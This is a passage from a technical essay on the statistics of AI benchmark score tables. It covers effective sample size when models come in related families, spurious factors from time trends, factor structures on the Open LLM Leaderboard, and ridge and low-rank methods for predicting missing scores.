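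Battle and colleagues also found that correcting for unwanted variation within each study before combining them worked better than correcting the pooled data, where differences between tissues and studies dominate. An evaluator who combines developers' reports with public leaderboards should likewise remove differences between the sources first. But the usual correction in genetics subtracts leading principal components, and in benchmark data the first of these is the general factor. Subtracting it would suit a study of smaller groups of benchmarks but not one of general ability.

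Pooling samples across tissues also lost relationships specific to one tissue, and adding more samples of the same mixture was unlikely to recover them. A network pooled over several generations of AI models could similarly miss a relationship that holds only in the newest ones.

One compromise is to start from a network estimated on a larger, related population. *Signpost Testing to Navigate the Parameter Space of the Gaussian Graphical Model* describes a test of whether this improves the estimate for the smaller population. It uses breast tumours with oestrogen receptors to help estimate the network for tumours without them, and the test was significant in every dataset. An evaluator could use the same test to check whether a network estimated from older AI models improves the estimate for a handful of new ones.

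### Where benchmarks differ from genes

The sample sizes in these studies don't apply directly to benchmarks. A network of 18,882 protein-coding genes has about 178 million possible links, compared with 4,950 for 100 benchmarks, so chance produces far fewer extreme values in a benchmark table. Benchmarks also correlate much more strongly with one another than individual genes do with survival. Twenty independent models can therefore reveal a general factor, even though data from 20 patients would give almost no information about which genes predict survival. The findings about weak signals are more relevant to the smaller groups that remain after removing the general factor.

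Biologists can also collect more samples. The recount3 collection has 316,443, and a new patient is usually unrelated to the previous ones. Evaluators have only the limited number of AI models that developers release, and many of these are variants of one another, so adding more models to the table may add little new information.

Evaluators can measure how noisy a model's score is more easily than biologists can measure noise in their data, because they can usually rerun the model on the same benchmark at modest cost. But biologists can check a proposed link against decades of laboratory work on how genes interact, as Battle and colleagues did with several databases of known pathways. Evaluators have much less to check a link against because so few benchmarks have been validated.

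## Related models, common trends and the effective sample size

The formulas so far treat the rows of a score table as independent draws, but AI models are often related. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, point out that many entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard come from a small number of base models. These include fine-tunes (base models with extra training), merges (the combined weights of several models) and quantisations (copies stored at lower numerical precision). Counting related models as separate evidence is called pseudo-replication.

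### How much a family of models is worth

Suppose $n$ models fall into families of $m$ models each. On any benchmark, the scores of two models from the same family have correlation $r$, and the scores of models from different families are uncorrelated. Equivalently, a share $r$ of each benchmark's variance lies between families and the rest lies within them.

Take two unrelated benchmarks and write $x_i$ and $y_i$ for model $i$'s standardised scores. Their sample correlation is roughly the average of the products $x_iy_i$. It is zero on average, and its variance is

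$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{k} E(x_ix_k)\,E(y_iy_k).$$

For each model $i$, the inner sum contains a 1 for the model itself, $r \times r$ for each of its $m-1$ relatives, and zero for every other model. The variance is therefore $[1+(m-1)r^2]/n$. With independent models it would be $1/n$, so the effective sample size is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)r^2}.$$

The correlation $r$ is squared because a related model repeats a coincidence only if it resembles the first model on both benchmarks. An average score involves only one benchmark, so the formula for averages uses $r$ instead of $r^2$ and gives a smaller effective sample size.

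Sixty models in 12 families of five, with $r = 0.8$, have an effective sample size of $60/(1 + 4 \times 0.64)$, or about 17. The table shows how this number changes for 60 models with different family sizes and values of $r$.

| Models per family | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 48 | 37 | 32 |
| 5 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 10 | 18 | 9 | 7 |

Adding more models from the same families soon adds little to the effective sample size. With 12 families and $r = 0.8$, the limit is $12/0.64$, or about 19. The effective sample size is smaller when families differ in size. If one of the 12 families had 27 members and the others had three each, the 60 models would count as about 6.5 independent ones.

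Ilić and Gignac removed near-duplicates before their factor analysis, which is a reasonable precaution but throws away some information. Keeping one model from each of the 12 families would leave 12 independent models, whereas the full set is equivalent to 17.

### What the usual methods get wrong

Schäfer and Strimmer's shrinkage intensity divides the estimated sampling variance of the correlations by their average square. The numerator is calculated from the scatter of the products $x_iy_i$ across models, using a formula that assumes the models are independent. The denominator contains the actual noise, including noise caused by model families.

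With 100 unrelated benchmarks and the 60 models above, the numerator is about 0.016 per correlation and the average squared correlation is about 0.060. The estimated intensity is therefore 0.27, well below the best intensity of 1, and more than half of the squared error remains after shrinkage. Multiplying the numerator by $n/n_{\text{eff}}$, here 3.56, raises the estimate to about 0.95.

A strong general factor makes this mistake hard to see. If every pair of benchmarks correlates at 0.56, the best shrinkage intensity for the 60 related models is about 0.09, and the formula gives about 0.07. The two values are close only because the formula also overestimates the variance of strong correlations, as described earlier, which offsets the error from ignoring model families.

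The families distort factor counts more. With 60 independent models and 100 unrelated benchmarks, the non-zero eigenvalues would range fairly smoothly from 0.1 to 5.2. With the 12 families, 11 eigenvalues lie between roughly 3 and 13, and nearly all of the other 48 are below 1. The 11 large eigenvalues describe differences between the families' average scores and together account for more than 80% of the variance. A scree plot would show a clear drop after the 11th.

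Parallel analysis would usually accept all 11 as factors. It shuffles each column separately, which breaks up the families as well as any relationship between benchmarks, so the shuffled tables look like tables of 60 independent models. Split-half replication doesn't reveal the problem either, because models from the same family end up in both halves. A fairer test keeps each family within one half. An audit of agent-safety benchmarks, covered two sections later, applies the same idea by resampling whole developers rather than individual models.

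### Efron's question about microarrays

An evaluator might hope to check from the scores alone whether the models are independent. Efron (2009) asked the same question about gene data in *Are a set of microarrays independent of each other?* A microarray measures the activity of thousands of genes in one tissue sample, so each array corresponds to an AI model and each gene to a benchmark.

Efron's main example had 20,426 genes and 63 people, 44 of them healthy. After Efron subtracted each gene's average, the arrays of two healthy people, numbers 31 and 32, had a correlation of 0.805. He found that the evidence that the two arrays were related was borderline, although it looks overwhelming on a scatter plot with more than 20,000 points.

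The difficulty is partly algebraic. Let $Z$ be a score table with $n$ rows and $p$ columns, after subtracting the row and column averages. The similarities between rows are the entries of $ZZ^{\top}/p$, and those between columns are the entries of $Z^{\top}Z/n$. Their average squares are

$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(ZZ^{\top}ZZ^{\top})}{n^2p^2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{\operatorname{tr}(Z^{\top}ZZ^{\top}Z)}{n^2p^2},$$

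which are always equal, because moving a matrix from one end of a product to the other doesn't change the trace. Both sets of entries also average zero. Correlated genes therefore make independent arrays look related, and related arrays make independent genes look correlated. In Efron's data both sets of correlations had a standard deviation of 0.283.

Correlated genes also carry less information about whether two arrays are alike. Efron proved, for normal data in which one set of correlations applies to every row and another to every column, that $p$ columns count as

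$$\frac{p}{1+(p-1)\alpha^2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the root-mean-square correlation between columns. With rows and columns exchanged and equal families, this is the formula for $n_{\text{eff}}$ above. The theorem also shows that the same factor applies when the two benchmarks being compared are themselves correlated. Efron estimated $\alpha$ at 0.241, which reduces 20,426 genes to 17.2.

Benchmarks are far more correlated than genes. If 100 benchmarks all correlate at 0.68, they are worth only about two uncorrelated benchmarks for measuring how similar two models are. Subtracting each model's average score would remove most of the general factor and considerably raise this effective number of benchmarks, but it would also remove any similarity in general ability, which is probably the main thing related models share.

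Efron got a clearer answer by using information from outside the table, the order of the arrays in the study. If the arrays were independent draws, their order wouldn't matter. But the leading eigenvector of the correlations between arrays had a block of large values at arrays 27 to 32. Only three of 5,000 random reorderings produced blocks as pronounced, a p-value of 0.0006. In a prostate cancer study with 102 men, the measurements drifted steadily from the first array to the last.

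Evaluators can run a similar test for developers or base models by comparing the average similarity within families to its value after randomly reassigning the family labels. This test remains valid when the benchmarks are correlated, because reassigning the labels leaves the table unchanged. It can miss relationships that the labels don't record, such as two developers training on the same data.

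*Inference with Transposable Data* (2010) models correlations between arrays and between genes together. It finds that correlated arrays lead to wrong test statistics and significance levels, while correlated genes do not seem to affect estimates of the share of false discoveries. For benchmark tables, where models correspond to arrays and benchmarks to genes, this suggests that an analyst who tests many benchmarks at once should worry more about related models than about related benchmarks.

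### Borrowing from the study of species

Biologists who compare species have the same problem, and they can use a family tree to help with it. In 1985, Joseph Felsenstein described an extreme case in which 40 species form two groups of 20 close relatives. The 40 species are effectively two data points, so two traits that are unrelated within each group can still correlate strongly across all 40 if the groups' ancestors happened to differ in both.

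Phylogenetic comparative methods use the tree to correct for this. The simplest version assumes that each trait drifts at random along the branches, so two species resemble each other in proportion to the history they share. An $n \times n$ matrix $C$ records these expected similarities. The estimated covariance matrix of the traits is then

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n-1}(X - \mathbf{1}\hat\mu^{\top})^{\top} C^{-1} (X - \mathbf{1}\hat\mu^{\top}),$$

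where $X$ is the table of traits, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones and $\hat\mu$ holds the estimated ancestral values. Felsenstein's own procedure gives the same result by subtracting one relative from another, dividing by the standard deviation that their time apart would produce, and working down the tree.

If $C$ is right, this makes estimates from the 60 models in 12 families as precise as estimates from 60 independent models, because each difference between siblings becomes a separate piece of evidence. So the effective sample size of 17 applies to an ordinary correlation computed from the table, and an analyst who knows how the models are related can get more precise estimates.

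The gain depends on benchmarks covarying within families in the same way as between them, which may well not hold for AI models. Siblings might differ mainly in size, which would move all their scores together, or in fine-tuning, which might raise some scores and lower others. Having too few questions also reduces reliability more for comparisons between siblings. In the earlier example, the models' true accuracies had a variance of 100 and a 100-question benchmark added an error variance of 24, giving a reliability of 0.81. With $r = 0.8$, only 20 of the 100 lies within families, so the reliability for comparisons between siblings is $20/44 = 0.45$.

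When traits outnumber species, $\hat R$ is singular. In 2019, Julien Clavel, Leandro Aristide and Hélène Morlon published a penalised version for such data and applied it to the brain shapes of New World monkeys. One form uses linear shrinkage with $\hat R$ in place of the sample matrix and sets the intensity by cross-validation. The method can also estimate how strongly the traits follow the tree, often with Mark Pagel's parameter $\lambda$. This multiplies the similarities between species in $C$, so 0 means independence and 1 means the full resemblance implied by the tree.

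Applying this to AI models would require a record of which model each was derived from and how much each training stage changed it. A tree may also be the wrong structure, because a merged model has several parents, and a model trained on the outputs of another developer's model can acquire abilities from that model without inheriting any weights. Biologists have a similar problem because bacteria swap genes across species, and they use networks instead of trees. Developers often don't disclose their training data, so even a network would have missing links. An evaluator could start with a rough version that assigns one similarity to models with the same base and a lower one to models with the same developer. The evaluator could then estimate both similarities from the scores and check whether the conclusions hold under reasonable changes to them.

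### Trends that look like factors

Models that have no common ancestor can still be related through trends over time. Two unrelated series that wander over time often correlate strongly. For random walks, in which each value is the previous one plus an independent shock, Philip Ernst, Larry Shepp and Abraham Wyner proved in 2017 that the correlation between two independent walks has a standard deviation of about 0.49, however long the series are. The standard deviation would be about the same for five independent observations of two unrelated variables.

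Alexei Onatski and Chen Wang extended this to factor analysis in *Spurious Factor Analysis* (2021). They considered a large number of long series that wander independently, so there are no common factors. Principal component analysis nevertheless finds a few dominant components. For simple random walks, after subtracting each series' mean, component $k$ takes a share

$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. That is 61% for the first component, 15% for the second and 7% for the third.

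A random walk changes little from one observation to the next, so a few slow curves describe most of its path. The first is half a wave over the whole period, the second a full wave, and the third one and a half waves. Each series is a random mixture of these curves, so the components are the curves themselves. Collecting a longer series doesn't help, because each curve's share of the variation stays the same. Onatski and Wang recommend repeating the analysis on the changes from one period to the next, where the spurious factors disappear.

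The effect is weaker when only some of the series are nonstationary. *Principal Component Analysis for a Mix of Stationary and Nonstationary Variables* (2026) simulated 100 unrelated series, some stationary and some nonstationary, with 100 observations each, and the first three components explained 38% of the variance. The paper also tested a criterion that correctly finds no factors in such data, but only reliably with 600 or more observations.

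Benchmark scores fit this theory only partly. Each row of a score table is a separate model, and models released in the same month can be very different, so the scores don't form one smooth path. Most benchmarks also trend in the same direction, upwards. If release date accounts for 40% of the variance of every benchmark and the benchmarks are otherwise unrelated, each pair correlates at 0.4, and 100 of them produce a leading eigenvalue of 40.6. This large eigenvalue is not due to chance, so it would remain with more models released over the same period. But it wouldn't appear among models released in the same month, and it grows as the table covers more time. With a steady trend, doubling the period quadruples the variance due to date and raises the correlation from 0.4 to 0.73.

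The slow curves seem more relevant to the smaller factors. Scores on an easy benchmark rise early and level off near 100%, while scores on a hard one stay near zero and rise late. Even if a single ability drives both, one linear factor can't fit both curves, so a second component will contrast the easy benchmarks with the hard ones. An analyst might label the two groups "basic" and "advanced" reasoning when they differ only in difficulty.

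The closest equivalent of Onatski and Wang's remedy is to compare each model with its predecessor from the same developer and see which scores rose together by more than usual. Subtracting a trend by date is easier but riskier, because if general ability rose over the period, the subtraction would remove part of that ability from the scores along with anything else that changed.

### Six structures for one leaderboard

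Hardy and colleagues studied 4,287 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, the largest public table, using answers to individual questions from its six benchmarks. Fitting a factor model to thousands of questions is impractical, so they repeatedly drew small random sets of questions from each benchmark and fitted six competing structures to each set.

The table gives the medians of two of their measures over the random sets. CFI is the fit measure described earlier. AUC is another name for AUROC, so 0.5 is again what guessing would score. Here it is calculated for predictions on held-out data.

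| Structure | CFI | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Six unrelated factors, one per benchmark | 0.31 | 0.90 |
| One general factor | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| A general factor that acts through six benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Six correlated benchmark factors | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| A general factor plus six unrelated benchmark factors (bifactor) | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| A general factor plus six correlated benchmark factors | 0.86 | 0.58 |

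Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which predicts best and fits second best. The most flexible structure fits the correlations more closely but predicts little better than guessing, so it seems to be fitting noise.

None of the six structures reaches the usual CFI standard of 0.95. In each, some pairs of questions remained correlated after accounting for the factors. This can happen when questions share a quirk, such as an answer format that loses some models marks whatever the question is about. Hardy and colleagues also reassigned the questions to benchmarks at random, and the CFI of the bifactor structure fell by only about 0.05. So most of its fit comes from the general factor and the flexibility of the extra factors, and only a little from grouping the questions by their actual benchmarks.

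This comparison doesn't adjust for related models. The bifactor structure was significantly better than every simpler one in all the random sets of questions, but those tests treat several thousand entries as independent, and every set reuses the same models. The general factor is so strong that I doubt adjusting for related models would remove it. The smaller factors and the leftover correlations are less certain, because a few large families of related models could produce both.

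Hardy and colleagues allowed for relatedness when they split up the variance of the benchmark scores. Differences in difficulty between the benchmarks accounted for 43%. The contributor (the account that submitted the model, together with whether the model was still available) accounted for 8.6%, the architecture for 4.2% and the type of tuning for 1.9%. Interactions and unexplained variation made up the rest. Subtracting each benchmark's mean removes the differences in difficulty, so for correlations, contributors account for 8.6/57, or about 15%, of the remaining variance. Contributors still mattered more than architecture when the researchers used coarser or finer groups.

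That share suggests a within-family correlation much lower than 0.8 for models that share only a contributor. But models can also share an architecture and a type of tuning, and these components add up. Large families matter even when $r$ is small. With $r = 0.15$, a family of 100 raises the variance of a correlation by a factor of $1 + 99 \times 0.0225 = 3.2$.

Hardy and colleagues also report that about 40% of all the variation is linked to model size. This figure includes differences between groups in how much they benefit from size, and the formula counts these differences at the average size as well as those that arise as size varies. The formula would therefore attribute some variance to size even if every model were equally large. The average size trend alone accounts for 13.5% of the variance, or 26% excluding differences in difficulty.

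### Separating size from capability

If model size drives much of the general factor, an analyst might remove the effect of size and look for capabilities in the remaining variation. Kearns tried this with 4,395 models from the same leaderboard and 19 subtasks of the reasoning test BBH.

An ordinary factor analysis with five factors gave one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. Kearns then transformed the scores to follow an S-shaped curve that starts at the level of random guessing and flattens near 100%, and also let the logarithm of the number of parameters predict the factors. The resulting "structured capabilities model" had three sizeable factors, with 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor mainly reflected model size, and that this is also the best explanation of Ilić and Gignac's general ability.

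But Kearns also fitted the transformed scores without model size. The three largest factors then explained 41%, 37% and 14%, almost exactly the same as with size included. The transformation therefore split the dominant factor, and including size hardly mattered. The new factors still depend on size. A curve based on the number of parameters explains 38%, 55% and 42% of the variation in them, similar to the 47% for the original dominant factor.

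A simpler calculation in the thesis tests the claim more directly. Kearns fitted each subtask's scores with an S-shaped curve in model size and correlated the residuals. The average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, and the largest eigenvalue fell from 11.7 to 9.3 out of a possible 19. Size therefore explains part of the general factor, but models with the same number of parameters still differ a great deal in overall ability. But the number of parameters is only a rough measure of the resources behind a model, because two models of equal size can have very different amounts of training data. A better measure might explain more.

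Kearns's three factors also resemble the early and late curves described above. The first rises earliest as models get larger and reflects tasks such as counting objects. The second rises later, and the third appears mostly in the largest models and reflects tasks with many steps. Kearns interprets them as distinct capabilities that emerge at different scales, but they could also be a single ability measured by tasks of increasing difficulty. The transformation should correct for the effect of difficulty if its curve is the right shape, but it can't recover differences between models that are all guessing.

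### A correlation that changes sign

The correlation between the mathematics benchmark MATH and the reasoning benchmark MuSR is a good test of these explanations. It is about +0.5 across all 4,576 models on the leaderboard but −0.64 in a curated subset of 188. Sha and Zhao attribute the reversal largely to model size, but in their own analysis it persists after controlling for the number of parameters. The correlation is then −0.63 in the subset and +0.32 in the 3,502 models of the full table whose size they could determine. If size explained the reversal, these two correlations should have been close together.

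Related models don't explain it either. Sha and Zhao's 95% interval for the subset, which assumes that the 188 models are independent, runs from −0.71 to −0.54. If the models came in families of five, with a correlation of $r = 0.8$ within each family, they would carry as much information as 53 independent models, and the interval would widen to about −0.77 to −0.44. The interval would include zero only if the 188 models carried no more information than about ten independent ones.

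The choice of models is a more likely explanation. The subset contains the models with public scores for every subtask, and well-known models are over-represented. At least 161 of the 188 have 14 billion parameters or more, so they probably differ less in general ability than the models in the full table do. Differences in training style then have more influence on the correlation.

Suppose that general ability raises both scores and contributes a variance of $G$ to each, while training style contributes a variance of 1 but raises one score as it lowers the other. The correlation is

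$$\frac{G-1}{G+1}.$$

It equals +0.5 when $G = 3$ and −0.64 when $G = 0.22$. The spread of general ability in the subset would have to be about a quarter of that in the full table, though a smaller reduction would be enough if training styles also varied more.

Hardy and colleagues found some evidence for such an effect of style. After accounting for general ability, models that used a chat template, the message format in which developers train chatbots, did much better on the instruction-following test IFEval, slightly better on MATH and clearly worse on MuSR. Sha and Zhao's subset also fits this pattern, since IFEval and MuSR correlate at −0.61 there after controlling for size. To test the explanation, someone could compare the correlation between MATH and MuSR among models that used a chat template with the correlation among those that didn't, at similar levels of general ability.

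## Predicting missing benchmark scores

Predicting missing scores doesn't require knowing why benchmarks correlate. An evaluator who has run a new model on five benchmarks may want only a rough estimate of its scores on fifty others. If earlier models that did well on the five also did well on the fifty, the prediction can succeed whether the cause is a common ability, model size or test format. This is the best use of regularised covariance estimates, because shrinkage makes the covariance matrix invertible, as prediction requires, and reduces the average error by which predictions are judged.

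### Weighting the known scores

Suppose we know a model's standardised scores $z$ on some benchmarks and want to predict its score on another one with a weighted sum, $b^{\top}z$. Let $R$ hold the correlations among the known benchmarks, and $r$ their correlations with the missing one. The expected squared error is

$$1 - 2b^{\top}r + b^{\top}Rb,$$

which is smallest when $b = R^{-1}r$. If two known benchmarks are near-duplicates, $R$ is almost singular and the weights become erratic. Smola therefore adds a small constant $\lambda$, called a ridge, to the diagonal:

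$$\hat z = r^{\top}(R + \lambda I)^{-1}z.$$

With exact correlations and no ridge, this is the best linear prediction whatever the distribution of scores. If the scores are normally distributed, it is also the conditional mean, which is the average score of all models with the same known results.

As an example, take a model that is 1.5 standard deviations above average in algebra and 0.5 above in coding, with no reading score. Reading correlates at 0.6 with algebra and 0.8 with coding, and algebra and coding correlate at 0.7. With Smola's ridge of 0.01, the weights are

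$$b = \frac{1}{1.01^2 - 0.7^2}\begin{pmatrix} 1.01 \times 0.6 - 0.7 \times 0.8 \\ 1.01 \times 0.8 - 0.7 \times 0.6 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.09 \\ 0.73 \end{pmatrix},$$

so the prediction is 0.09 × 1.5 + 0.73 × 0.5 = 0.50. If reading scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, that is a score of 55, give or take about 6. Algebra gets little weight because the coding score already provides nearly all the information that algebra has about reading.

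The ridge has little effect here, but it has a large effect when the known benchmarks are near-duplicates. Suppose the two known benchmarks correlate at 0.98, their sample correlations with the missing one are 0.75 and 0.65, and the model scores 1.0 on the first and 0.5 on the second.

| Ridge | Weight on first benchmark | Weight on second benchmark | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.85 | −2.15 | 1.78 |
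| 0.01 | 2.02 | −1.31 | 1.36 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | −0.08 | 0.71 |

Without a ridge, the prediction is far higher than either known score because the weights magnify a difference of 0.10 between two sample correlations. That difference could easily be noise.

A ridge of $\lambda$ gives the same predictions as shrinking the whole correlation matrix towards the identity with intensity $w = \lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Shrinkage multiplies $r$ by $1-w$ and turns $R$ into $(1-w)R + wI$, which equals $(1-w)(R + \lambda I)$, so the factor $1-w$ cancels. A ridge of 0.1 is therefore equivalent to a shrinkage intensity of about 0.09. This shrinkage leaves the eigenvectors and the ranking of the correlations unchanged, but it changes the predictions and often improves them. The choice of target matters too, since shrinking towards constant correlation would pull the weights towards equality instead of towards zero.

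### Correlations from a handful of shared models

The formula needs a correlation for every pair of benchmarks, and in most collections few models have taken both tests. Epoch AI calculated correlations for benchmarks in its public database, keeping a set in which every pair had at least five models in common. It used Spearman correlations, which compare the models' ranks, because scores flatten out as models approach 100%. The medians are the 0.68 (across categories) and 0.79 (within a category) used in earlier examples. (Epoch AI's text gives the number of benchmarks as both 17 and 15, and in one place lists the two medians in reverse order.)

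With five models, a rank correlation without ties can only be a multiple of 0.1. Swapping two neighbouring models lowers a perfect correlation from 1.0 to 0.9, which is about the size of the gap between the two medians. A single correlation of 0.7 from five models has a 95% interval from roughly −0.5 to 0.98. The medians are steadier because they summarise more than a hundred pairs, but those pairs reuse many of the same models.

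Epoch AI also warns that the correlations depend on which models took each test. Results for METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI can complete, run from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Nearly any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so other benchmarks could more easily rank its models differently. If release date accounted for half the variance of every benchmark, correlations of 0.68 and 0.79 would drop to 0.36 and 0.58 among models released at the same time. A table that covers six years would therefore overstate how well one benchmark predicts another for this month's models.

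### Impossible matrices and filled gaps

Correlations computed from different sets of models can contradict one another. Suppose algebra and coding correlate at 0.9 in one set of models, coding and reading at 0.9 in another, and algebra and reading at 0.3 in a third. No complete table of scores could produce these three numbers, because if two of the correlations are 0.9, the third must be at least 0.62. The correlation matrix has eigenvalues of 2.43, 0.70 and −0.13. The composite score "algebra minus 1.5 times coding plus reading" would have a variance of −0.55, and algebra and reading together would appear to explain 125% of the variance in coding.

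Smola repairs such a matrix by raising every eigenvalue below one millionth to one millionth, then rescaling the diagonal to 1. In the example, this changes the correlations to 0.81, 0.81 and 0.32. The repaired matrix is valid but almost singular, so prediction still needs a ridge. Shrinking the original matrix towards the identity with an intensity above 0.12 would also remove the negative eigenvalue. Neither repair identifies which of the three correlations was wrong.

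Another approach is to fill the gaps with predicted scores before computing the correlations. This makes benchmarks look more alike than they are, because predicted scores lack the noise of real ones. Suppose two benchmarks each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.5, and an analyst fills in 77% of the second one's scores by regression on the first. The covariance stays at 0.5, but the filled scores have a variance of only 0.25. The variance of the second benchmark therefore falls to 0.42, and the correlation rises to 0.77. Filling the gaps with the benchmark's average has the opposite effect. If half the scores were missing, it would lower the correlation from 0.5 to 0.35.

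Low-rank completion has the same effect on a whole table. It fills the gaps by assuming that scores vary along only a few directions, so counting the dimensions of the filled table partly recovers that assumption. For tables with many gaps, Smola mostly uses expectation maximisation, which avoids the problem by adding back the missing variance. In the example, it adds 0.75 to the variance of each filled score, which restores the correlation of 0.5. The method then re-estimates the correlations, refills the gaps and repeats until the values settle. It assumes that, given the observed scores, whether a score is missing does not depend on its value. Smola calls this unlikely because a model's age, developer and popularity influence which tests it gets.

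### Eleven score tables

Smola's paper examines which few benchmarks an evaluator should run on a new model to predict its scores on the rest. It tests the conditional mean as the predictor on 11 score tables. Each test estimates the correlations from nine tenths of the models and treats the remaining tenth as new. Holding out each tenth in turn, for five random divisions of the models, gives 50 tests per table.

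The measure of success is $R^2$, where 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no better than guessing each benchmark's average among the old models, and a negative value means worse than that guess. The results below use five known benchmarks. The expected $R^2$ is the value that predictions from the selected benchmarks would have if the estimated correlations were exact.

| Table | Models | Benchmarks | Cells filled | Expected $R^2$ | Actual $R^2$ | Five random benchmarks |
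|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 5,452 | 57 | all | 0.921 | 0.920 | 0.890 |
| MTEB (text-embedding tasks) | 263 | 56 | 77% | 0.849 | 0.790 | 0.744 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 118 | 114 | 31% | 0.709 | 0.593 | 0.563 |
| BenchPress, early version | 83 | 49 | 34% | 0.756 | −0.085 | 0.120 |

When thousands of models have scores on every benchmark, the method works almost exactly as the theory predicts. On the pooled leaderboards, most of the shortfall arises because the held-out models lack scores on some of the selected benchmarks. On BenchPress, the estimated correlations are so poor that the predictions are worse than guessing the average. Those same correlations give an expected $R^2$ of 0.756, so an evaluator who relied on it would not know that the predictions were poor. No way of choosing the five benchmarks did significantly better on BenchPress than choosing at random.

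The number of models matters as much as the gaps. When Smola used only a tenth of the models on the pooled leaderboards, or about 12, the $R^2$ for carefully chosen benchmarks fell to about 0.14, the same as for randomly chosen ones. The results barely changed when he used a tenth of the models in the MMLU table, which is still more than 500.

More regularisation seemed to help where data were scarce. Shrinking towards the identity with an intensity of 0.3 raised the $R^2$ on BenchPress from −0.085 to 0.182, and computing each correlation directly from the shared models, without expectation maximisation, raised it to 0.301. But results on BenchPress vary so much between tests that these gains may be due to chance. On MMLU, where the correlations are already precise, the same shrinkage lowered the $R^2$ of Smola's recommended selection from 0.919 to 0.882.

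That recommended selection uses facility location, which picks benchmarks so that each of the others is highly correlated with at least one selected benchmark. The first version of the paper recommended choosing benchmarks by mutual information, a measure of how much can be learned about the other scores from the selected ones. The current version withdraws that recommendation. Mutual information had appeared to beat another method only because rounding errors decided an exact tie in that method's first choice.

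### BenchPress and rank-2 completion

In 2024 Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto published an earlier low-rank prediction method, "observational scaling laws". An ordinary scaling law predicts performance from the computing power used in training, usually for one developer's models. Ruan and colleagues instead extracted a few principal components from many public models' scores on standard benchmarks, then fitted a separate curve from those components to each task they wanted to predict. The second component emphasised mathematics and coding, and the third mostly reflected programming. The method requires scores for every model on the same fixed set of benchmarks.

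Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, dropped that requirement. They enlarged BenchPress to 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of the cells filled, and gave the same name to a method that predicts every empty cell from whatever scores a model has. The method first stretches percentages near 0 and 100 with the transformation $\ln(s/(100-s))$ and standardises each benchmark. It then predicts

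$$\text{overall level} + \text{model offset} + \text{benchmark offset} + u_1v_1 + u_2v_2,$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ belong to the model and $v_1$ and $v_2$ to the benchmark. To fit the factors, it holds the benchmarks' values fixed while it solves for the models' values by ridge regression, then does the reverse, and repeats.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid some of each model's scores and predicted them from the factor structure, with a median error of 4.6 points. That is close to the limits of the data, since they note that rerunning a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points and that different testing software can shift it by more than 5. They also used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to predict the same scores from those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points when they hid the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.50 when they showed them. GPT-5.5 had probably been trained on text about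 the models and benchmarks, and with the names shown it predicted better than the factor structure did.

This result and Smola's failure on BenchPress come from very different tests, so they may not conflict. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a larger table and left at least half of each model's scores visible, typically 15 or more, while Smola's predictions used at most five. Smola also measured accuracy with $R^2$, which a few very large misses can make negative because it depends on squared errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used a median, which a few such misses barely change, and they say they chose it because some errors were very large.

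Two of their other error figures are too low because they include revealed scores as predictions with zero error. One is the median error of 3.93 points when predicting from five selected benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, HLE, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. They also chose these five using the same table on which they measured the error. The other comes from a test on 27 newly released models, each predicted only from models released before it. The median error was 4.83 points with five known scores and 2.57 with ten. If a model has 30 scores and ten are revealed, the median of all 30 errors lies between the fifth and sixth smallest of the 20 actual prediction errors, so three quarters of the predictions would be worse than the reported figure.

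### Models stronger than the earlier ones

A prediction formula learned from old models can fail on better ones. In the algebra and coding example, the two weights add up to 0.82, so if a new model scores 3 standard deviations above average on both tests, the formula predicts a reading score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. This prediction is correct on average for models from the same population as the old ones, because part of an extreme score is usually specific to the test. But if the new model is better at everything by the same amount, the prediction is about 5 points too low.

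Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, measured how serious this is. Their task was slightly different: they predicted a model's average on a benchmark from its answers to 50 of that benchmark's questions. They compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with full results for at least 84 models. In one test, they chose at random which models to fit the methods to and which to predict. In the other, they fitted the methods to the weakest half of the models and predicted the strongest 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for four of the methods.

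| Method | New models similar to old ones | New models stronger than old ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the 50 answers | 4.8 | 4.6 |
| Ridge regression | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Low-rank completion | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Plain average with a correction | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Ridge regression predicts scores much better than a plain average for models similar to those it was fitted on, but its error is about three times as large as the average's for stronger models. Asking more questions hardly helps. With 200 questions, the regression's error for stronger models is 11.1 points, compared with 2.0 for the plain average. This is probably because regression gives no weight to questions that every weak model got wrong, since the results on them don't vary. Solving those questions therefore doesn't raise a stronger model's predicted score.

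The correction in the last row is more robust. It uses predicted answers to all the questions, including the 50 the model has answered, and adjusts the plain average by the difference between the predictions for the unasked and the asked questions. If the predictions are too low by the same amount for both groups, the error cancels. However, the correction requires the model's answers to a random sample of the benchmark's questions, so it can't predict the score on a benchmark the model has never taken.

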